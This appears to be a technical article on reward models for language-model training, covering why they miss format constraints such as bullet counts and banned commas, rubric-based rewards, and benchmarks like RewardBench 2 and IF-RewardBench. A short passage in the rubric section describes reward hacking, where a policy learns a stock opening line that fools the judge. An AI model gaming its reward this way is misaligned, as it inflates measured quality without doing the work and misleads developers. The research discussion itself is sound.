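# Why reward models miss strict formats and detailed constraints, and whether explicit rubrics fix it

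## Reward models, output constraints and rubrics

A reward model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that scores the answers of a language model in training, called the policy. The policy writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This became common practice around 2022 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the scores replace direct human judgement because people can't read answers as fast as a policy produces them.

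Many prompts put conditions on the answer, such as "Summarise the report in exactly three bullet points, without commas, for a reader who distrusts statistics." An answer can be fluent and accurate and still have four bullet points or a stray comma. Several research groups claim that reward models miss such errors, and that scoring against a rubric (a written list of criteria for the prompt, each judged separately) gives the policy a better signal. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this claim most directly in *OpenRubrics*. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in a survey of rubric research titled *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, cite two papers to support their statement that splitting an instruction into checklist items consistently beats reward models that output a single number.

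The claim has two parts. The first is that reward models too often score an answer that violates the prompt above one that follows it. The second is that training with a rubric, either in place of the reward model or inside it, produces a policy that follows prompts better. The first could be true without the second, because whatever applies the rubric might make the same mistakes as the reward model. Rubrics might also help for some other reason, such as describing good answers more fully, with the format requirements contributing little.

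### How a policy learns from scores

The raw material is usually a pile of comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard procedure: a model that has already had some supervised training answers each prompt twice, and a person marks the better answer. To turn these marks into scores, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry rule, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

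$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73 and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs.

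Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding five points to every answer to a given prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. So no particular score means that an answer meets every demand, and the better of two bad answers can look just like the better of two good ones. The comparisons also record which answer the labeller chose, but not why. If a labeller prefers a lively summary with four bullet points to a dull one with three, the fitted model rewards whatever sets the lively answer apart, including the extra bullet. If both answers have three bullets, the pair carries no information about bullet count. A reward model could still learn to respect a bullet count, given enough pairs in which the count decides the preference, but whether it does is an empirical question.

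The developer then uses the reward model to train the policy, aiming for a high average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Developers include it because the reward model is only accurate on answers similar to those it was trained on.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is one way to do this training. It modifies an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses an additional network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead has the policy answer the same prompt several times (64 times per question in *DeepSeekMath*), and the reward model scores each answer. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard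 deviation. It then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

Because of the division, small differences in reward can produce the same training signal as large ones. Four answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 come out as +1, +1, −1 and −1, and so do four answers with rewards of 0.71, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.69. A reward model that scores rule-breaking answers slightly higher than the others therefore pushes the policy towards them about as hard as one that scores them much higher. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the comparison.

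Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the scoring during training. It takes pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and adjusts the policy directly by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

where π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how strongly the method holds the policy to that starting model. This is the Bradley-Terry rule again, with the policy's own probabilities doing the work of the score. In words: make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and push harder where the policy currently has the order wrong. People need not supply the labels. A developer can sample several answers, let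 a reward model or a rubric rank them, and use the top and the bottom as the pair. The policy then learns only from whatever distinguishes the two.

In both methods, the reward model only scores finished answers. If the policy never produces three bullets without a comma, even accurate scoring cannot select that answer. Forcing a format takes a different kind of tool, such as software that restricts which tokens the model may generate next.

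### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Developers typically build it by adding a single output layer to a language model and fitting it to preference pairs as described above. A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that writes an assessment, often with reasoning, and then gives a score or names the better of two answers.

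In the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that generative reward models typically do better than scalar ones (which they call "discriminative") built on the same base model in some reasoning tasks, especially picking the best of several answers. Generative models also take more time per answer. The finding comes mostly from mathematics and code, so it is only loose evidence about format constraints such as bullet points and commas. A clearer benefit of a generative judge is that it can write out its reasoning. If it writes "the second answer contains a comma" before it decides, a developer can check whether that is true. However, the judge may not look for commas at all.

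A few lines of code can check some requirements, such as whether a response contains a comma, without a learned model. A verifier is any language model or program that decides whether a single criterion is met.

### The request as a rubric

The three-bullet request makes four demands. Two are strict format constraints, meaning demands on the form of the answer that a program can check exactly: the number of bullets and the absence of commas. The other two are nuanced constraints, whose fulfilment takes judgement: the answer has to be a summary of this report, and it has to suit a reader who distrusts statistics. A good answer should also read well, which the prompt doesn't mention. Written out as a rubric, with weights chosen only for illustration:

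| Criterion | Kind of demand | Verifier | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer has exactly three bullet points | strict format | program | 2 |
| The answer contains no commas | strict format | program | 2 |
| The bullets give the report's main points accurately | nuanced | language model | 3 |
| The summary suits a reader who distrusts statistics | nuanced | language model | 2 |
| The prose is clear and hangs together | nuanced, not in the prompt | language model | 1 |

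The first four criteria are hard rules because the prompt explicitly demands them. The last is a principle, a criterion for a quality the prompt doesn't mention. Some hard rules are strict format constraints, but not all are. The demand about the distrustful reader is as explicit as the one about commas, but no program can check whether a response meets it.

Chen and colleagues call criteria like these atomic because each is either met or not. They distinguish atomic rubrics from analytic ones, which grade several dimensions on a scale, and holistic ones, which give a single overall verdict.

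To train on a rubric, a developer has to turn the verdicts into one reward, a step known as aggregation. The commonest rule is the weighted sum, which Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write as

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, c_k the k-th of K criteria, w_k its weight and s the verifier's verdict on it, here 1 for met and 0 for not met. Dividing by the total weight keeps the result between 0 and 1.

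Suppose one answer is excellent in every way except that it contains a comma, so it earns 8 of 10 points, a reward of 0.8. Another keeps both format rules and summarises the report accurately, but it is full of percentages and rather clumsy, so it earns 7 points, a reward of 0.7. The answer that breaks the comma rule scores higher, even though the rubric states that rule plainly and every verdict is correct. Under GRPO, a group of these two answers would push the policy towards using commas. An all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 only if every criterion is met, would give both answers 0, so the policy would learn nothing from the pair.

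A rubric can fail at several separate points, which people who claim that rubrics fix reward models tend to treat as one. First, someone has to decide what to check, and two competent people could write opposite criteria. For a reader who distrusts statistics, one might ban figures while the other requires figures with their sources and uncertainty. Second, the verifier has to check each criterion correctly, which can be hard even for simple rules. A program that searches for commas will reject "1,200", which the person who wrote the prompt might have accepted. Third, the results have to be aggregated, which causes the problem just described.

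Finally, the policy might learn from its reward that opening with "this summary relies on no statistics" gets the judge to mark the fourth criterion as met, whatever follows. That would be reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse.

### Forerunners

Researchers were scoring model outputs against written rules before the field adopted the word "rubric". Sparrow, a dialogue agent that DeepMind presented in 2022, learned partly from people who judged whether its replies broke particular rules, one at a time. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published the same year, gave a language model a set of written principles and had it produce the feedback. Rule-based rewards followed in 2024. Shan and Shao describe them as using combinations of natural-language rules directly as rewards, for safety and control.

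Sparrow's rules and the principles of Constitutional AI apply across prompts. Shan and Shao use this to distinguish a constitution, which is fixed before any prompt arrives, from a rubric in the narrower sense, which depends on the prompt. A format demand such as "exactly three bullet points" could not appear in a constitution because it is right for one request and wrong for almost all others, so a person or a model has to write such criteria for each prompt.

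### Benchmarks for following instructions

Three tests recur in this research. All three were originally designed to measure how well a language model's own answers (the policy's outputs) follow instructions.

IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), tests only instructions that a program can check. It has 541 prompts using 25 types of instruction, such as "exactly N bullet points" and a ban on commas. Strict scoring checks the answer as written. Loose scoring also checks versions with the first line, the last line or the asterisks for bold and italics removed, and counts the instruction as followed if any version passes. An answer that opens with "Sure, here it is:" and then gives three comma-free bullets fails the comma rule under strict scoring but passes under loose scoring. Zhou and colleagues point out that strict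 scoring fails some answers over trivia, while loose scoring passes some that break the rule, such as an answer that meets its word limit only after its first line is removed.

Papers also report IFEval accuracy either per instruction or per prompt, so two papers' IFEval scores may not be comparable. Per-prompt accuracy counts a prompt only if the answer follows every instruction in it. Under strict scoring, GPT-4, as of November 2023, scored 83.6% per instruction and 76.9% per prompt.

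*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) covers nuanced constraints by splitting 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions and reporting the share that a response satisfies. Even a minor deviation counts as a no. Style, one of its five constraint types, includes suiting the text to an audience, so a requirement to write for a distrustful reader would fit there. The researchers used GPT-4 to answer the questions for the full set, after comparing it with human experts and crowd workers.

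One InFoBench experiment bears directly on rubrics. Three experts rated answers first on a scale from 1 to 5 and then with the yes/no questions, and they agreed with each other more on the questions, particularly for the harder instructions. This is some evidence that splitting a judgement into parts makes it more consistent, though the experts always used the questions second, when they had already read the answers. The experiment also tested human raters, not models. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) has since reused InFoBench material to test whether judges give the right verdict on each constraint.

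*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds constraints to an instruction one at a time, up to five, across 820 instructions. Programs check the closed tasks, and a language model judges most of the open ones. The benchmark is still in use. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports results on it for instructions that code can't verify.

FollowBench's soft satisfaction rate is the share of individual constraints that the answers meet. Its hard satisfaction rate is the share of instructions for which the answer meets every constraint. The gap between the two rates grows quickly as the number of constraints increases. A model that meets each of five constraints 90% of the time, independently, has a soft rate of 90% and a hard rate of 59%.

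## RewardBench 2: scalar reward models on precise instructions

IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench grade the answers a policy writes. To test a reward model, researchers need several answers to the same prompt and must know which ones follow the instruction. They can then see which answer the reward model scores highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, with 1,865 prompts in six subsets. The Precise Instruction Following subset is directly relevant to format constraints. The other five cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic (Focus) and questions with several equally good answers (Ties).

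### How the subset works

The precise-instruction subset has 160 prompts. Each combines a question that a real user asked a chatbot with one constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u". The questions come from unreleased conversations, so developers of reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. Malik and colleagues took the constraints from IFBench, a newer benchmark of the same type as IFEval. They removed combinations that made no sense, such as a rule about variable names attached to a question that involves no code.

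Five strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the answers, and a program for each constraint checked which answers complied. Each item has one compliant answer and three non-compliant ones. One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. A non-compliant answer gives much the same definition as the compliant one but puts emojis only at the end of the whole answer.

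A program can check whether an answer contains the letter "u", but not whether a stilted answer that avoids the letter is better than a good one that uses it. Malik and colleagues say it isn't clear in advance which should win, so they tried to keep the conflict out of the data. All four answers to a prompt come from the same model, which holds general quality roughly constant. This also helps with a bias they found elsewhere, that reward models score text from their own base model slightly higher. They dropped the constraints that damaged the prose most, such as making each word start with the next letter of the alphabet, and checked every item by hand to make sure that compliance hadn't spoiled the answer.

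All this makes a low score hard to excuse, but it also makes the test narrow, since it only contains demands a program can check. A reward model could get every item right and still fail to penalize a response that ignores a request to write for a reader who distrusts statistics.

### Three chance levels

A reward model earns a point when it scores the compliant answer highest of the four, so random scores would earn 25%. Malik and colleagues tested generative judges with two methods. The judge either sees all four answers and picks the best, or rates each one separately from 1 to 10, with answers tied for the top rating splitting the point. Chance is 25% with both methods. Malik and colleagues publish each judge's better result, which gives judges a small advantage over scalar models.

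Other researchers score judges on the same benchmark differently. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), the judge compares the correct answer with each of the three wrong ones, and the item counts as a win only if the correct answer beats all three. A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would win 12.5% of the time, or less if some comparisons ended in ties, which this protocol allows. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) counts each comparison separately, so chance is 50%. A judge that gets each comparison right 80% of the time, independently, would score 80% under the *Voting with the Graph* protocol but 51% under the *Open Rubric System* one. Readers who compare published scores without checking the protocol can therefore be off by about 30 points.

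Scalar models avoid this problem. They give each answer one score, so an answer beats the other three exactly when it has the highest score, and chance accuracy stays at 25%. All the scalar results below use this best-of-four scoring.

### What scalar models score

The last row of the table comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), and the other rows come from Malik and colleagues. When both papers score the same Skywork model on this subset, their results agree to within about a point. Every column except Ties and the overall average shows the percentage of items correct. The Ties score also depends on the margins between scores.

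| Scalar reward model | Precise instructions | Overall | Factuality | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 40.3 | 75.8 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 82.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 41.9 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 41.9 | 76.1 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 44.4 | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 |
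| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 67.8 | 86.5 | 87.9 | 83.1 | 97.3 | 99.2 | 83.9 |

Precise instructions are the weakest subset for every model in the table. The older models give the top score to a rule-breaking answer in more than half of the items. Their scores still partly reflect the rules, because 40% accuracy is well above the 25% expected by chance. Accuracy of 40% with four answers is also better than it looks, since it roughly corresponds to beating a single wrong answer two times in three. This estimate extends the Bradley-Terry rule to four answers, so that each answer's chance of coming first is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores. Under that rule, 40% corresponds to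 a typical lead of about 0.7 points for the compliant answer.

With 160 items, a score of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the differences among the first four rows mean little. That includes the difference between the two RM-RB2 models, which Malik and colleagues trained on the same mixture of preference data. Moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the factuality score by 7 points and the mathematics score by 8, but had no detectable effect on the precise instructions score. Changing the data mixture didn't help much either. The best reward model for each of their 18 combinations of base model and training data scored between 31.9% and 45.0% on this subset.

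Starting from an instruction-tuned model may have helped. The reward models that Malik and colleagues built on the base versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B both scored 36.2%, while those built on the instruction-tuned versions both scored 44.4%. Perhaps a model trained to follow instructions is also better at recognising when another model has followed them.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M is a newer model and often the strongest scalar baseline. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 86.5 on RewardBench 2 overall, the highest of the trained reward models in that comparison. It scores 67.8% on precise instructions, up from about 40% for its predecessors, but this is still its worst subset, 15 points below mathematics. It picks a rule-breaking answer about one time in three. These results date from July 2025, and later scalar models may have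 narrowed the gap further.

It isn't clear what produced the improvement. Liu and colleagues trained the V2 models on 26 million preference pairs, which language models and human annotators had filtered from a pool of 40 million. The 40M version adds discarded pairs with the labels reversed. But a reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on the same 26 million pairs scored only about 50%, so the data alone can't explain the improvement. Their main experiments on data quantity leave out RewardBench 2, which didn't exist at the time.

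### Why a scalar model might miss a constraint

Take the request for a summary in exactly three bullet points, and suppose that one answer is plain and has three bullets while another is richer and has four. A scalar model has learned, in effect, to give 1.2 points for the richer detail and to deduct 0.4 for breaking the limit. The numbers are invented. The answers are otherwise equal, so the gap is

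$$r_{\text{four}} - r_{\text{three}} = 1.2 - 0.4 = 0.8, \qquad \sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$$

The model prefers the rule-breaking answer with probability 0.69. It does penalize the fourth bullet, since it would prefer the three-bullet answer with probability 0.60 if both answers had the same detail. But the penalty is too small, and any penalty below 1.2 would still leave the two answers in the wrong order.

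In the precise-instruction subset, the four answers are of similar quality, so a reward for detail should do less harm. A penalty of 0.4 with nothing to offset it corresponds to about 33% accuracy on a best-of-four item, near the bottom of the range Malik and colleagues found. Real scalar models might therefore have small but nonzero penalties.

If the penalty is small, the most likely reason is that few training pairs are decided by a constraint. If the model had a separate feature for "breaks a limit set in this prompt", this rarity would only make the estimate noisy. But a cruder feature, such as the number of bullets, would combine these pairs with pairs where no limit applies. Imagine 100 pairs in which one answer has an extra bullet. In 95 of them, the prompt sets no limit and labellers choose the longer list 60% of the time. In the other five, the extra bullet breaks a limit and labellers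 choose the longer list only 10% of the time. The longer list then wins 57.5% of all pairs, so the best-fitting score for an extra bullet is ln(0.575/0.425), or +0.30. The model would add that score even when the prompt forbids the extra bullet, where the right value is about −2.2.

This explanation is conjecture. Malik et al. and Liu et al. report how many preference pairs they used, but not how many of those preferences depended on a constraint. Labellers may also miss violations, in which case even a model that fit their labels perfectly would learn not to penalise those violations.

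#### Length and formatting

The best-measured bias of scalar models concerns style. RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one and writes each in three styles, from concise to long and heavily formatted. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons, and the wrong answer does in hard ones. Liu and colleagues report that an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters picked the correct answer in 88.9% of easy comparisons but only 42.1% of hard ones, which is below the 50% expected by chance. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 92.1% on easy comparisons and 54.0% on hard ones.

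Such a bias could easily outweigh a format rule, especially one that demands brevity or plain text. But it can't explain the whole problem. The 40M Skywork model has little of the bias left, scoring 97.6% on easy comparisons and 93.5% on hard ones, yet it still fails a third of the precise-instruction items.

There is weaker evidence that policies learn the bias in training. Xie and colleagues cite a policy trained with a Skywork reward model. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, falls from 55.1% to 50.3% when the scoring controls for style. They take this as a sign that the policy learned to win through length. However, their table shows that controlling for style lowered the policy's win rate even more before this training, from 51.3% to 42.8%, so the drop alone is little evidence about the reward model.

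#### Sensitivity to the prompt

Both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt, so a reward model can get many pairs right by learning what good answers look like in general, without checking them against the prompt. But scalar models clearly use the prompt to judge the topic. They score around 90% or more on Focus, where a model that always ignored the prompt would do badly because the wrong answers are competent replies to a slightly different question.

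Scalar reward models may neglect constraints in the prompt. Benchmark accuracy can't distinguish a model that ignores a constraint from one that processes it but fails to check whether the answers meet it. A direct test would score the same two answers with and without the constraint in the prompt and measure how much the gap between their scores changes.

#### Counting in a single pass

A scalar model can't write "sentence one, emoji; sentence two, no emoji" before it gives its score. Rules about letters should be especially hard, because language models process text in chunks of several letters and would have to recall the spelling of each chunk. This explanation is plausible but untested in these papers. If it is right, accuracy should be lowest for constraints that need a long tally, and judges that write out their reasoning should have a clear advantage. The published scores don't break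 the subset down by constraint, and on the subset as a whole some generative judges do no better than scalar models.

### Does a single number have to fail?

Chen and colleagues write that scalar reward models often reduce many-sided judgements to coarse signals. Taken strictly, their argument is that a scalar reward must in principle lose the information about constraints, because quality has many dimensions and a scalar has only one.

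The argument doesn't work as it stands, because rubric scores are also combined into a scalar before they reach the policy. A reward of 0.8 doesn't show whether an answer broke the comma rule or lost points for dull prose. Rubric rewards and scalar reward models both map a prompt and an answer to a number, so a scalar reward model with enough capacity and suitable data could learn to reproduce the rubric's scores.

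A single score can also represent a strict rule. If general quality runs from 0 to 1 and compliance adds 2, every compliant answer scores higher than every non-compliant one, however good the non-compliant answer is otherwise. Combining several judgements into one number loses detail, but the ranking can still be right.

The benchmark results also count against the strong version of the argument. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B start from the same 8-billion-parameter model and use the same Bradley-Terry training objective, but the first scores 44.4% on precise instructions and the second 66.3%. If the limit were built into scalar rewards, changing the data and training settings would not shift the score by 22 points.

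The main difference is that a developer using a rubric sets the penalty for a comma, whereas a scalar model has to learn it from preference pairs in which commas may hardly matter. A verifier checks for the comma separately, so good prose elsewhere is less likely to affect that verdict, although it can still offset the penalty when the scores are added up. A developer can also add a criterion for a new kind of constraint without collecting new preferences, and can look up which verdict was wrong when a score seems odd.

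Xie and colleagues offer some evidence that explicit criteria need less data. Bradley-Terry training adjusts a network's weights, whereas their method adjusts a written rubric that a judge reads. They derived a rubric with five general headings from 70 preference pairs. With it, a Qwen3-8B judge's overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 74.4 to 80.9. The Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2, though the 40M Skywork model scored 86.5. The judge had most of its ability before it saw the rubric, and it needs repeated votes to perform at its best. The same rubric applies to every prompt, so it contains no hard rules taken from a particular request. The result supports rubrics as a way to improve a judge in general with little data, but it provides little evidence on whether they help with precise instructions, such as writing three bullets or avoiding commas.

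### Errors among the best answers

Unlike a benchmark, training doesn't give every mistake the same weight. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train policies with 17 of their reward models. Nine came from the same model family as the policy, had preference data that covered the kind of prompts used in the PPO runs, and scored from 49.8 to 68.7 on RewardBench 2. Their policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on nine standard tests. Two more reward models from the same family, trained only on preference data with other prompts, scored 65.6 and 66.7 on the benchmark, but their policies reached only 58.5 and 57.0. A reward model from a different family scored 72.9, yet its policy reached only 54.5, barely above the 54.1 it had before training. Above a modest level, overall accuracy is evidently a poor predictor of how well a reward model trains a policy.

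Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a theoretical reason to look at where the errors fall. They describe an imperfect reward model as one that puts answers in the wrong order. Let each answer have a true quality between 0 and 1, spread evenly over the answers that the starting policy gives. The reward model shuffles these answers and puts one with true quality q(u) at position u, where 1 is the top. If training finds the best policy under a Kullback-Leibler penalty of strength β, the average true quality of its answers is

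$$\int_0^1 q(u)\, w(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}$$

The weight w(u) grows steeply with u, so the answers the reward model ranks near the top matter far more than those it ranks near the bottom. With β = 0.05, a reward model that ranks everything correctly gives an average true quality of 0.95. Reversing the order of the worst half of the answers leaves that average at 0.95 to two decimal places, but reversing the best half instead lowers it to 0.55, hardly better than the untrained policy's 0.5. In their own calculations, Zhang and colleagues find that a reward model that ranks the top 10% correctly and misgrades the rest comes close to the ideal at moderate distances from the starting policy.

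For format constraints, the harm from a reward model's mistake therefore depends on how good the rule-breaking answer otherwise is. Failing to penalise forbidden commas in poor answers does little damage, since training moves the policy away from those answers anyway. Ranking a detailed four-bullet summary above an equally detailed three-bullet one, when the prompt asks for three, does more damage because training moves the policy towards answers of that quality. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on true quality, and a bias towards length breaks that assumption, so it's better to treat this as a guide than as a prediction.

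The theorem applies equally to rubrics, which also have trouble separating excellent answers because these often meet all the same criteria and tie. On one medical question, Zhang and colleagues' first rubric gave two strong answers 18 out of 20 each. A revised rubric, which included a criterion about urgent imaging, gave them 25 and 22 out of 27. Across 1,000 prompts, rubrics written from the prompt alone agreed with the reference judge, GPT-4.1, on 40.3% of pairs of good answers and 66.2% of pairs of weaker ones. Revising the rubrics after comparing strong answers raised agreement on the good pairs to at most 49.2%. These figures count ties as errors, so they don't mean that the rubrics were worse than chance when they scored one answer higher.

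Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on medical questions with scalar and rubric-based rewards. The policy trained with a scalar Bradley-Terry model won 26.8% of comparisons against a stronger reference model and scored 0.304 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with expert-written grading criteria. The policy trained with rubrics written from the prompt alone won 21.7% and scored 0.300, while the one trained with rubrics revised using several diverse pairs of strong answers won 34.4% and scored 0.351.

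The comparison somewhat favored the rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote them and judged the win rates, and a smaller version checked the criteria. The scalar model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 5,000 preference pairs from the starting policy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scalar models can do better with millions of pairs. Even so, the rubrics written from the prompt alone didn't beat the scalar model. The improvement came from the criteria that GPT-4.1 added after comparing strong answers.

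## IF-RewardBench: whether judge models notice a broken constraint

A rubric only improves the training signal if the judge applying it assesses each criterion correctly. RewardBench 2 doesn't test this, because it only records which of four answers a model scores highest. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the individual verdicts in *IF-RewardBench*. They gave each judge an instruction, an answer and a list of the instruction's constraints, asked whether the answer followed each constraint, and compared the judge's verdicts with human ones.

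### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints each. Of these, 393 are single requests, 202 come at the end of a longer conversation whose earlier demands still apply, and 247 include a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything). For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote all eight answers. RewardBench 2 also uses a single model for all the answers to an instruction.

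Wen and colleagues used checking programs for the instructions that came with them. For the rest, two annotators judged every answer independently, and a third person reviewed all their disagreements and about a third of the other cases. The annotators' agreement at this stage was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a later round of cross-validation it was 0.87, but that figure compares annotators with the final verdicts, and these annotators could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them. The 0.67 is a better guide to how well two people agree independently. In the final labels, 74.6% of the constraints are marked as followed.

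Wen and colleagues also tested whether judges rank answers correctly. They treat one answer as better than another only if it follows every constraint the other follows and at least one more. If one summary has the right number of bullets but contains a comma, and another has no commas but too many bullets, neither counts as better. The ranking score is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the judge orders every pair correctly, 0 at chance and −1 if it orders every pair backwards. For a judge that never gives ties, a score of 0.6 means it orders 80% of pairs correctly.

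### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt with five constraints, and a judge checks each answer against each constraint, giving 20 verdicts. The answers satisfy the constraint in 15 of these checks and violate it in five. If the judge detects only one violation and marks everything else as followed, it gets 16 of 20 verdicts right. Its accuracy is 80%, although it missed four of the five violations.

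To expose such judges, Wen and colleagues report two F1 scores, one for followed constraints and one for broken ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

For broken constraints, TP is the number of violations the judge catches, FP the number of followed constraints it wrongly marks as broken, and FN the number of violations it misses. The judge in the example scores 2/(2 + 0 + 4) = 0.33. For followed constraints, "followed" is the positive label instead, and the judge scores 30/(30 + 4 + 0) = 0.88. A judge that marked every constraint as broken would catch all five violations but score only 0.40 on broken constraints, because it would also wrongly mark the 15 followed ones.

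The score for broken constraints matters more for training, because the differences in reward between answers come from their violations. If one of the four answers breaks no constraints, two break one each and the last breaks three, correct verdicts would give rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.15, +0.23, +0.23 and −1.61. If the judge catches only one of the five violations, in the last answer, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, and the advantages become +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. The policy still learns to avoid the worst answer, but training reinforces the two answers with one violation as strongly as the compliant one.

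Real judges can look accurate in the same way. *MCJudgeBench* labels 653 constraints "yes", "partial" or "no", and 555 of them are labeled "yes". A program that always printed "yes" would therefore be 85.0% accurate. Only three of the 11 judge configurations tested beat that, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 80.9%. The judges are still more useful than the program because they find some violations, but their accuracy doesn't reflect this. Most of them also marked partly met constraints as "yes" more often than as "partial".

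### How the judges scored

The table gives selected results. "With checklist" is the ranking score when the judge marks each constraint and an answer's score is the share of constraints it follows. "Without checklist" is the ranking score when the judge assesses whole answers.

| Judge | F1, followed | F1, broken | Ranking, with checklist | Ranking, without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
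| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 | – |
| GLM-4.6 (open) | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-3-32B (open) | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Qwen-3-8B (open) | 0.848 | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.097 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | – | – | – | 0.133 |
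| RRM-32B (generative reward model) | – | – | – | 0.072 |

Every general model in the table scores within 0.08 of humans on followed constraints. On broken constraints, Gemini-3-Pro scores 0.06 below humans, the best open model (GLM-4.6) scores 0.21 below, and Qwen-3-8B scores less than half the human figure. Qwen-3-32B's two scores nearly match those of the hypothetical judge that missed four out of five violations.

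The human score of 0.744 is rather low. Wen and colleagues obtained it from people who hadn't worked on the labels. If those people's misses and false alarms were about equally common, they missed roughly a quarter of the violations. Some of these misses are probably disagreements about what a constraint requires, so a judge that disagrees with the labels on such constraints may not be wrong.

Wen and colleagues tested the dedicated reward models only on whole answers, so they couldn't calculate F1 scores for these models. The best of them, the Skywork model, ordered about 57% of pairs correctly. In Wen and colleagues' own runs on the precise-instruction subset of RewardBench 2, it beat GLM-4.6 by 64.4% to 51.3%, but GLM-4.6 ranks answers better on IF-RewardBench, even without a checklist. The Skywork model's skill with constraints that a program can check evidently doesn't extend to the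 wider range of constraints in that benchmark.

Special training may work better when it targets individual constraints. *IF-CRITIC* (2025), from largely the same group, describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained to check instructions against a list. The model reportedly had a higher average F1 than Gemini-3-Pro on other benchmarks, but Wen and colleagues did not include it among the 22 judges they tested on IF-RewardBench.

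### What the checklist adds

Every general model that Wen and colleagues tested with and without a checklist ranked answers better with it. However, the judges compared answers in pairs without the checklist and marked them one at a time with it, so the checklist may not account for all of the improvement.

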